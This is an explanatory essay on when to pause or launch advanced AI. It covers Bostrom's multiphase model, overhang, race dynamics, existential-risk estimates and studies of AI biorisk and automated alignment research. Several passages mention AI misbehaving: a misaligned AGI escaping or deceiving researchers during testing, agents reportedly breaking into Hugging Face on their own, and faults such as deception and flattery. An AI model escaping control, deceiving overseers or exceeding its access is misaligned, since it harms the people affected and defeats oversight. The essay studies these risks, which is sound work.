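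Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, renamed the idea "d/acc" in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The name is modelled on "e/acc", the slogan of people who want to accelerate technology in general, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wants faster work on defences such as air filtering, vaccines and secure software. He prefers defences that need no powerful authority to run them, because he fears that an institution strong enough to suppress every dangerous technology would itself be dangerous.

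In a January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, he considered what to do if superintelligence might come before the defences are ready. His first choice was to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that were not enough, he suggested building industrial-scale AI chips so that they stop working without regular authorisation from several international bodies. Those bodies could then cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This would create the sort of central authority he distrusts, but he wanted the bodies to be able to authorise only all the chips or none, so that nobody could use the system against a rival.

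### A pair that is hard to separate

Air filters are an easy case because they are of little use to an attacker, but brain research is harder. Someone might want to hasten uploading, since people know roughly how humans behave and a copied human might keep human values. The same person might want to slow neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person's brain.

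Much of the research that leads to uploading also leads to neuromorphic AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought that an attempt at uploading might well produce neuromorphic AI instead. Even successful uploading has uncertain benefits. Nobody knows how an upload would behave once someone modified it, and a copy that could do a person's job might not preserve that person's values. Uploads would also probably build AI, so humanity would face two transitions instead of one.

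Whether hastening uploading improves humanity's chances depends on numbers that nobody knows. If AI alone carries a 30% risk, humanity has a 70% chance of survival. If uploading carries a 10% risk but lowers the later risk from AI to 20%, the chance rises to 72%. If it lowers the later risk only to 25%, the chance falls to 67.5%, and hastening it would be a mistake.

Indirect effects are even harder to foresee. Bostrom thought faster computer hardware was probably bad for humanity's long-term prospects, though he credited it with enabling the internet, which helped a community concerned about AI to form. He thought existing hardware was already good enough for many such uses. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections the same notes record, replied that people could have thought the same in the 1960s. Her point is a reason to concentrate on technologies that protect people directly and would be hard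 to misuse, but not a reason to abandon differential development.

### Bostrom's multiphase model

The same idea can apply to the stages of a single technology. In Bostrom's single-launch model, someone could launch a superintelligence today, and safety work always proceeds at the same rate. His multiphase model drops both assumptions.

Phase 1 is the time until AGI exists. Safety researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they do not know what design AGI will have, so Bostrom expects moderate progress. Phase 2 begins when AGI is ready and lasts as long as its owners hold it back. Researchers can then test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at first, then diminishing returns as the easier problems run out. He divides Phase 2 into four parts.

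| Part of Phase 2 | What researchers do | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of risk left at the end | Launch if risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Probe the real system while slowly raising its capabilities | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% | 2% |
| 2b | Continue with the help of advanced AI tools | 1 year | 25% | 52% | 8% |
| 2c | Work on harder problems, at about the pace of Phase 1 | 5 years | 5% | 40% | 32% |
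| 2d | Do fundamental research | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling | 54% |

The lengths and rates are Bostrom's assumptions for one scenario, and the shares follow from them. The last column comes from the threshold formula in his single-launch model. Its values rise down the table because waiting becomes less worthwhile as safety work slows.

Suppose that AGI is ready today and launching it carries a 20% risk. That is far above 2%, so the planner waits through 2a, which lowers the risk to about 14%. This is still above 8%, so the planner also waits through 2b. The risk is then about 10%, well below the 32% at which waiting through 2c would make sense, so the planner launches after 1.3 years. The best pauses often end exactly when one of these parts ends, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years.

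Bostrom's own calculation also includes discounting, a better life after launch, and risk aversion. It gives the following pauses, counted from the day AGI is ready.

| AGI is ready | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
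| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The starting risk is today's risk. In the lower three rows, it falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, so a later AGI needs a shorter pause.

The length of these pauses also depends on the death rate while AGI is ready but not yet launched. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise the death rate than to lower it, because they could help people make bioweapons, while new medicines take years to reach most patients. If the death rate doubled when AGI became ready, the 1.3-year pause for a 20% risk in the top row would shrink to 6.6 months. If medicine instead cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the 6.3-year pause for an 80% risk would grow to 18 years.

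The model assumes that all the risk from AI occurs at launch, so it leaves out the danger that a misaligned AGI might escape or deceive researchers while they test it during a late pause. If that danger carried a 2.5% yearly chance of killing everyone, it would shorten the best pause as much as a doubled death rate would.

### What testing adds

So far the planner has known the risk exactly. Bostrom also considers a planner who is unsure of the risk and at first thinks seven values, from 1% to 99%, are equally likely. This planner tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 90% risk will nearly always fail. But a system with a 20% risk passes four times in five and one with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten, so the tests hardly distinguish between those two.

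With tests, the planner can launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. If AGI is ready in five years and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20% to 17%. If AGI is ready today and progress in 2c is faster, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk slightly. Bostrom notes that the tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

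### When it pays to hurry

Bostrom then lets the planner shorten Phase 1 too. In one case, AGI is due in five years, the starting risk is 20%, and safety work during Phase 1 cuts it by 10% a year. If the planner can't change the date AGI arrives, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months and launch 5.3 years from now, at a risk of about 8%. If the planner can have AGI immediately, the best plan is to take it, pause for 1.3 years, then launch at a risk of about 10%.

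The planner accepts about two more percentage points of extinction risk to launch four years sooner. Nearly 10% of people would die in those four years at the model's death rate, though only about 3% would at the actual rate. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, launching sooner is worse unless other dangers are high. If those dangers carry a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, launching four years sooner avoids only 0.8 percentage points of risk.

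Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to go slowly at the end holds up better than the advice to hurry at the start, because the windfall comes whenever AGI does, and hurrying only brings it sooner. Hurrying also loses whatever safety work people would have done in Phase 1. It makes the launch safer only if something else limits the total time. Suppose that superintelligence will launch in five years whatever happens, and that work in Phase 1 cuts a 20% risk by 5% a year. If AGI arrives only at the end, the risk at launch is about 15%. If it arrives 1.3 years earlier and its owners spend that time testing it, the risk is under 9%.

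Even Bostrom's planner does not hurry the launch in the five-year scenarios when the danger is very high. With a starting risk of 80%, the best launch date is still two or three years after AGI was due. All these results depend on the size of the windfall, which Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured.

### The overhang argument

Another argument for going fast early is that a pause may end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Suppose governments forbid large training runs while manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and methods that developers can use all at once when the ban ends. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, partly because people would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. In the extreme case, the ban lasts until superintelligence can run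 on consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds it.

Abundant hardware also lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have made. *Superintelligence 27* adds that it helps small projects, which are less likely to be careful. Bostrom did see one possible advantage in a faster jump, because it would make a single project more likely to end up without rivals.

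The jump could be large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its researchers also estimated that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, developers could afterwards use about 20 times as much computing power and get about 8 times as much from each unit, for a combined jump of about 160-fold.

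But this jump would only return AI to the path it was already on. Superintelligence expected in three years would still arrive in three years, after a two-year gap with no new systems. A complete overhang therefore makes a pause nearly useless for safety, and harmful to the extent that people would have learned from the intermediate systems.

The overhang would probably be incomplete, because a pause would also slow investment. Companies buy chips largely because they expect better models to earn money, and they would buy fewer if they thought a pause would last. If both trends ran at half their usual pace for the two years, the jump would be about 13-fold and superintelligence would come a year later than before. The outcome therefore depends on whether investors expect the pause to last. A short pause with a known end date would leave the largest overhang for its length, since it would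 still be profitable to build data centres for use after it ends.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang to defend the company's strategy in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). He wrote that many at the company thought the safest path was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because starting early would leave less of an overhang. A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. Making more chips adds to the stock of hardware that permits a sudden jump, so the overhang argument does not support that expansion.

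The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in January 2023. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made chatbots much more useful. When critics said that this had hastened AI, he answered that without it people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. But in October 2023 he also wrote that a long, well-enforced global pause could reduce risk significantly if the world were united behind it. His pause would have covered the production of some computing hardware, which would remove much of the overhang but require more of governments.

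### Would the first to arrive stop?

Going fast and then pausing is a plan for one planner, but in reality the people who hurry may not be the ones who have to stop. Anyone who recommends speed now is therefore relying on a pause that others may have to carry out. In the five-year example above, a world that rushes to AGI and then fails to pause launches at a 20% risk, compared with about 12% if it had taken the full five years and then failed to pause.

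There are reasons to expect some restraint. Bostrom thinks the date of AGI depends mostly on technical difficulty and competition, while a few company leaders or policymakers may be able to choose how long to hold back a finished system. They could also examine the system itself, and evidence of danger might persuade a rival to stop too. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people less willing to pause later, when it mattered.

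The simplest late pause is for the leading developer to stop until a competitor catches up, which needs no treaty or regulator. But Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months and says it is unclear who holds it. With the rates in his model, a three-month pause would cut the risk by about a quarter, and a pause lasting the full 1.3 years of rapid progress would cut it by almost half. So even a short lead is worth using for a pause, if the developer is willing to give it up.

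The AI's owner may accept more risk than humanity should. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder warned that this can be rational for selfish actors and that competition makes it worse. Imagine a company that regards being overtaken as no better than extinction and expects its lead to last a year on average. Under Binder's model, it should launch at any risk below about 45%, even during Phase 2a, when each month of work makes the system much safer. At the same point, Bostrom's planner would wait until the risk fell to 2%. Few companies would describe being overtaken so starkly, but one that believes its rivals are reckless could reach nearly the same conclusion with good intentions.

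If no developer has much of a lead, a late pause requires an agreement. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres are idle. In July 2026 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors proposed a "verified slowdown" by both countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under the proposal, several companies would advance slowly in the open instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo wants them to disclose everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work.

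An agreement strong enough to stop everyone may make development hard to restart. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water each time. Those in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. Competition among several developers would probably end the delay, but a single international body would have no competitors.

Kokotajlo's scenario for a good outcome, called Plan A, accepts that possibility. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him, the pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms the best human experts but is not yet far beyond them. Plan A pauses late but does not move especially fast beforehand, because nations use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks alignment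 is probably solvable, but not in three months, roughly the length of Bostrom's Phase 2a. He does not expect people to solve it in time.

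## How dangerous is it to wait?

How long it is safe to delay superintelligence depends on what else could destroy humanity in the meantime. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so the estimates below are all judgements rather than rates calculated from past cases.

### Estimates for the century

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), he gave his best guess at the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within about a hundred years. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, unaligned AI at 1 in 10, and all dangers together at 1 in 6. He meant the figures to show only the right order of magnitude, a caveat that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), he gave no new numbers but judged that the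 nuclear risk had risen and the climate risk had fallen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) debated risks to humanity for months, though few changed their minds. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%.

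If S is the chance of survival over n years, the average yearly hazard is −ln(S)/n. Ord's estimate of total risk implies an 83.3% chance of survival, and his estimate for AI alone implies 90%. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving everything except AI is 0.833/0.9, or about 92.6%, which is a hazard of 0.077% a year. The table uses the same method for the tournament's estimates. The superforecasters' figures for separate dangers come from a summary by the researcher Rose Hadshar.

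| Who | Danger | Chance over the period | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Everything except AI | 7.4% in 100 years | 0.077% |
| Ord | Engineered pandemics | 3.3% in 100 years | 0.034% |
| Ord | Nuclear war | 0.1% in 100 years | 0.001% |
| Tournament experts | Everything except AI | 3.1% by 2100 | 0.04% |
| Tournament experts | Nuclear war | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% |
| Superforecasters | Everything except AI | 0.6% by 2100 | 0.008% |
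| Superforecasters | Nuclear war | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.001% |
| Superforecasters | Engineered pathogens | 0.01% by 2100 | 0.0001% |

The "everything except AI" rows for the tournament are rough, because medians from separate questions cannot be added or subtracted exactly. The superforecasters' figures for particular non-AI dangers add up to about 0.09%, far less than the 0.6% that remains after subtracting AI.

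Ord's estimate of the overall hazard is about ten times the superforecasters', and his estimate for engineered pathogens is more than 250 times theirs. Part of the difference arises because Ord counted any permanent loss of humanity's potential, while the tournament asked about the human population falling below 5,000. But the two also rank the dangers differently. Ord thought engineered pandemics were over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens.

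It is hard to know which group to believe. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. A question's wording can also change the answers. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. People used to thinking about probability are presumably less affected by wording, but nobody has shown by how much.

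All of these hazards are well below the 0.2% a year in the invented examples above. Ord's estimate is fairly close to the 0.1% that Trammell and Aschenbrenner took from Stern.

### Nuclear war

Surveys of nuclear risk often give much higher numbers because they cover smaller disasters. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, or roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year.

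A war that killed 10 million people would be endurable in Bostrom's sense. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and they expected only about one in fifty such wars to end in extinction. Ord knows of no established way that an all-out war with present arsenals would kill everyone, but he expects arsenals to grow, perhaps a great deal. When he spoke, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads had two years left.

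People could also reduce this hazard without superintelligence. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed thought that six policies, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. They gave the network only a 15% chance of being built, or 25% with $500 million in funding. Reducing the risk of pandemics doesn't require superintelligence either. Ord is enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms.

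### What present AI adds

Biological attacks have been rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes this to how few people both want to kill on a large scale and have the expertise to do it. AI could increase their number by giving anyone the expertise.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Most expected AI to do this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

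In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of whether AI models can help beginners carry out experiments, which is a different ability from answering questions about them. They gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time with safety filters switched off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

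Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

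The result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict it, and the median forecast was a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without. After seeing the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters in an earlier survey had expected the risk to rise to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, yet AI had already passed it when the later group gave its initial estimate of 0.3%. The two surveys questioned different people and defined an outbreak slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that such conditional forecasts are a poor guide to what people will believe once the condition is met.

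The trial leaves a great deal open, even about the models it tested. So few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its 95% confidence interval extends to 2.6 times the success rate of the group without AI, or about 17%. That would be an increase of more than ten percentage points, and a ten-point increase is the very size that *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats as alarming. Its model estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped attackers with planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. (Another version of the report gives 0.15% and 1.0%.)

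The study by Hong and colleagues can show even less about the models of 2026, which it did not test. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences. Such errors seem to have mattered, since an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave participants wrong advice. A better model could correct that, though it could not supply practical laboratory skill. However, the researchers provided the materials and the laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to obtain.

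Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the virology test, while novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55–61%. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute found that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used specialised AI models to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to develop biological weapons.

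AI has already begun to cause harm in computer security. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the alarm over the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model and reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own in July 2026. It also cites University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants using commercial chatbots to help design explosive devices. In biology, however, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a bioweapons project by itself.

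None of these figures is an estimate of extinction risk. Ord does not count Covid as an existential risk, although he thinks it may have killed more than 25 million people. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a hundred epidemics with over 100,000 deaths would destroy humanity. If the chance of such an epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, the yearly existential risk would rise by 0.012 percentage points, about a third of the yearly risk implied by Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

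This added danger counts against a pause that begins once capable systems are in public use, because the pause prolongs it. Waiting would not have added this danger if governments had stopped AI before it could help anyone make a pathogen. Safeguards would reduce the danger during a pause. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, the yearly risk of a large epidemic would be 1.25%, but that protecting models and requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders would together lower it to 0.4%. One of these measures was a requirement to keep the weights of leading models secret, but nobody can recall weights that a developer has already published.

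### Would the danger end?

Haste reduces the risk from waiting only if superintelligence would lower the hazard and keep it low. Thorstad doubts that humanity should expect such a fall, whatever the cause. As *Summary* describes his version, the "time of perils" hypothesis is that risk is high now but will drop below 1% a century within 50 centuries and stay there. This is a strong claim because 1% a century is lower than Ord's estimate of the current risk from engineered pandemics alone.

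Thorstad examines several reasons for believing that the danger will fall, including the hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. He replies that better coordination would not be enough, because a single country can hold 15% of the world's people and create serious risks by itself, and that governments are unlikely to become much more patient than their voters. He argues that settling other planets would help against some dangers but not against bioterrorism or misaligned AI. He also rejects the argument that richer societies will buy more safety.

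But Thorstad deliberately leaves out the reason that matters most here, which is Bostrom's suggestion that AI could place civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks. He mentions it in a footnote and says the question is too large for the paper. One reader complained that this was why most people believed in the time of perils. Such an entity could plausibly end most state risks. Nuclear war is possible because no authority stands above states, and this entity would be that authority. It could also watch for new pathogens everywhere at once. Wei Dai, another commenter, added that once civilization has invented nearly everything it can, no new technology will surprise it, so it can build defences against every known threat. He put the chance of some threat having no practical defence at perhaps 20%.

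A sceptic who writes as titotal thought it wishful to expect nearly all risk to vanish forever. He imagined a superintelligence that merely halved a risk of 20% a century, so that humanity could expect to last nine more centuries instead of four. That is far short of an astronomical future, but by his figures launching would still beat never launching as long as the launch itself carried a risk below about 56%.

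The less superintelligence would reduce the background hazard, the longer it makes sense to wait before launching it. Suppose that hazard is Ord's 0.077% a year, and the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. If a successful launch ended all danger, the best wait would be about 51 years. If it only halved the hazard, the best wait would be about 64 years, because each year of delay would forgo less protection.

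Superintelligence that protects people from other risks might also remain dangerous. One commenter, a software engineer, doubted that alignment was possible and expected people to contain AI systems instead, with some risk of escape in every century. If so, superintelligence would remove some state risks but add another.

### How large the hazard must be before haste pays

In Binder's model, waiting stops being worthwhile when the background hazard exceeds

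r × p/(1 − p)

where p is the current risk of launching and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The table gives the hazard at which an immediate launch becomes the best choice.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch risk 5% | Launch risk 10% | Launch risk 20% | Launch risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.27% | 0.57% | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.011% | 0.025% | 0.10% |

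Ord's hazard of 0.077% is too low to justify haste anywhere in the top row. In the middle row it does so only for a launch risk of 5%. The superforecasters' 0.008% would justify an immediate launch in just one case in the table, a 5% risk that safety work barely reduces. (On the person-affecting view, ordinary deaths from ageing and disease come to about 0.8% a year and swamp all of these hazards.)

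This comparison is slightly unfair to the superforecasters, who also thought AI was much less dangerous. People who worry about one of these risks tend to worry about the others, so it makes sense to combine each group's background hazard with its own figure for AI. When asked after the tournament to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 6%. Ord's figure for AI is 10%.

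| Who | Background hazard | Risk from AI | Yearly fall in AI risk that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.077% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Tournament experts | 0.04% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.008% | 1% | 0.8% |

The last column hardly varies, although the background hazards differ tenfold. Under any of these sets of beliefs, delay improves humanity's chances if a year of safety work removes at least one hundredth of the remaining risk from AI. Ord's row probably overstates the reduction he would require, because his 10% allows for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI this century, and the risk would be higher if one were launched.

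The more dangerous it is to wait, the faster safety work must reduce the launch risk to justify waiting. If AI systems short of superintelligence raised the background hazard to 0.5% a year, waiting would make sense to someone who put the launch risk at 10% only if safety work cut that risk by at least 4.4% a year. None of the estimates above comes close to 0.5%, but most of them date from 2022 or earlier, before AI could troubleshoot a virologist's experiments.

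## Does more time make AI safer?

If the background hazard is as low as Ord's estimate, waiting improves humanity's chances even when safety work makes slow progress. The minimum rate of progress needed depends on how dangerous a launch would be today and on whose interests count. The table below gives the smallest yearly fall in launch risk that justifies waiting a little longer. The middle column uses Binder's model with Ord's hazard of 0.077% a year. The last column uses Bostrom's person-affecting model with the actual death rate, about 0.8% a year, instead of his 2.5%.

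| Risk of launching today | Yearly fall needed if only humanity's survival counts | Yearly fall needed if only people now alive count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

To justify delaying AI, someone who cares only about people alive today needs roughly nine times as much safety progress as someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and safety work might well not achieve that much.

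### Why nobody can measure the rate

In the timing models, the yearly rates at which safety work reduces risk are assumptions, not measurements. An airline can measure its safety by counting accidents over millions of flights, but nobody has launched a superintelligence, and a failed launch might leave no one to record the result. Safety work that cuts the risk by 5% a year would lower a 20% risk to 19% in the first year. Even if people could repeat the launch, they would need about 25,000 launches with each year's methods to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

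The rate of safety progress measured today might also not hold during a pause. Safety researchers in 2026 get a more capable model to study every few months. During a pause they would get no new models, but they could use some of the staff and computers that now go into building them, so safety progress could speed up or slow down.

Expert opinion is a poor measure of whether safety work is succeeding. Bostrom points out that safety work can both make a system less dangerous and show people how dangerous it is. If researchers discover a serious fault that was there all along, estimates of the risk go up, although humanity is better off for knowing. Rising alarm therefore does not prove that safety work is failing.

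In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Christiano, now on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. According to the magazine, most people in the field still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. The researchers it quotes discuss how soon the danger might come, but none of them estimates how much an extra year would improve safety.

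That leaves researchers with indirect measures, such as how often successive models misbehave in tests, whether the tests predicted what the models did later, how well people can follow a model's reasoning, and how quickly someone can repair a known fault. Researchers have only recently begun keeping these records. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did not plan to start systematically tracking models' unintended behaviours until 2026.

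Safety work is easier to count than its effect on risk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working weeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and transfers from other work. Growth sped up after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. But 77% more work reduces risk 77% faster only if the newcomers achieve as much as the people already there. The figure also covers only one company, and an accident prompted some of the growth. If companies expand safety work mainly when something goes wrong, a delay with few accidents might produce less of it than the same number of years with many.

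### The pace of capability

AI capability has been measured for longer. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, called the model's time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons have doubled about every four months, or about eightfold a year.

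The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same proportional increase in horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

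AI's progress looks slower in real work than on tests. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly exaggerates what AI can do outside tests. He cites OpenAI's internal data, which show that the length of research tasks agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. But OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement: between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

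AI may also be speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they found benchmark scores since October 2025 have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and warns that the benchmark index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real improvement. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

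Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence. Naam's data are a good reason to doubt the extrapolation.

If capability research doubles in speed and safety research does not, a launch that was ten years away comes in five. A 20% risk that falls by 5% of its value each year would be about 15.5% at launch instead of 12%. It would stay at 12% only if AI sped up safety research just as much.

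### What automated researchers can repair

In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether AI models, which now help to develop their successors, could help alignment researchers as much. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. Two of its authors are at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

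They chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and obedience to disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public tests, whose questions the agents could not see, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

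The score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed, combined across tests so that failing any one test made the total zero. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on another test that the agents did not know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers covered 85% of the distance on deception and the humans covered 20%.

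The contest was uneven because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep revising, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. Starting the agents from a human idea did not affect their performance.

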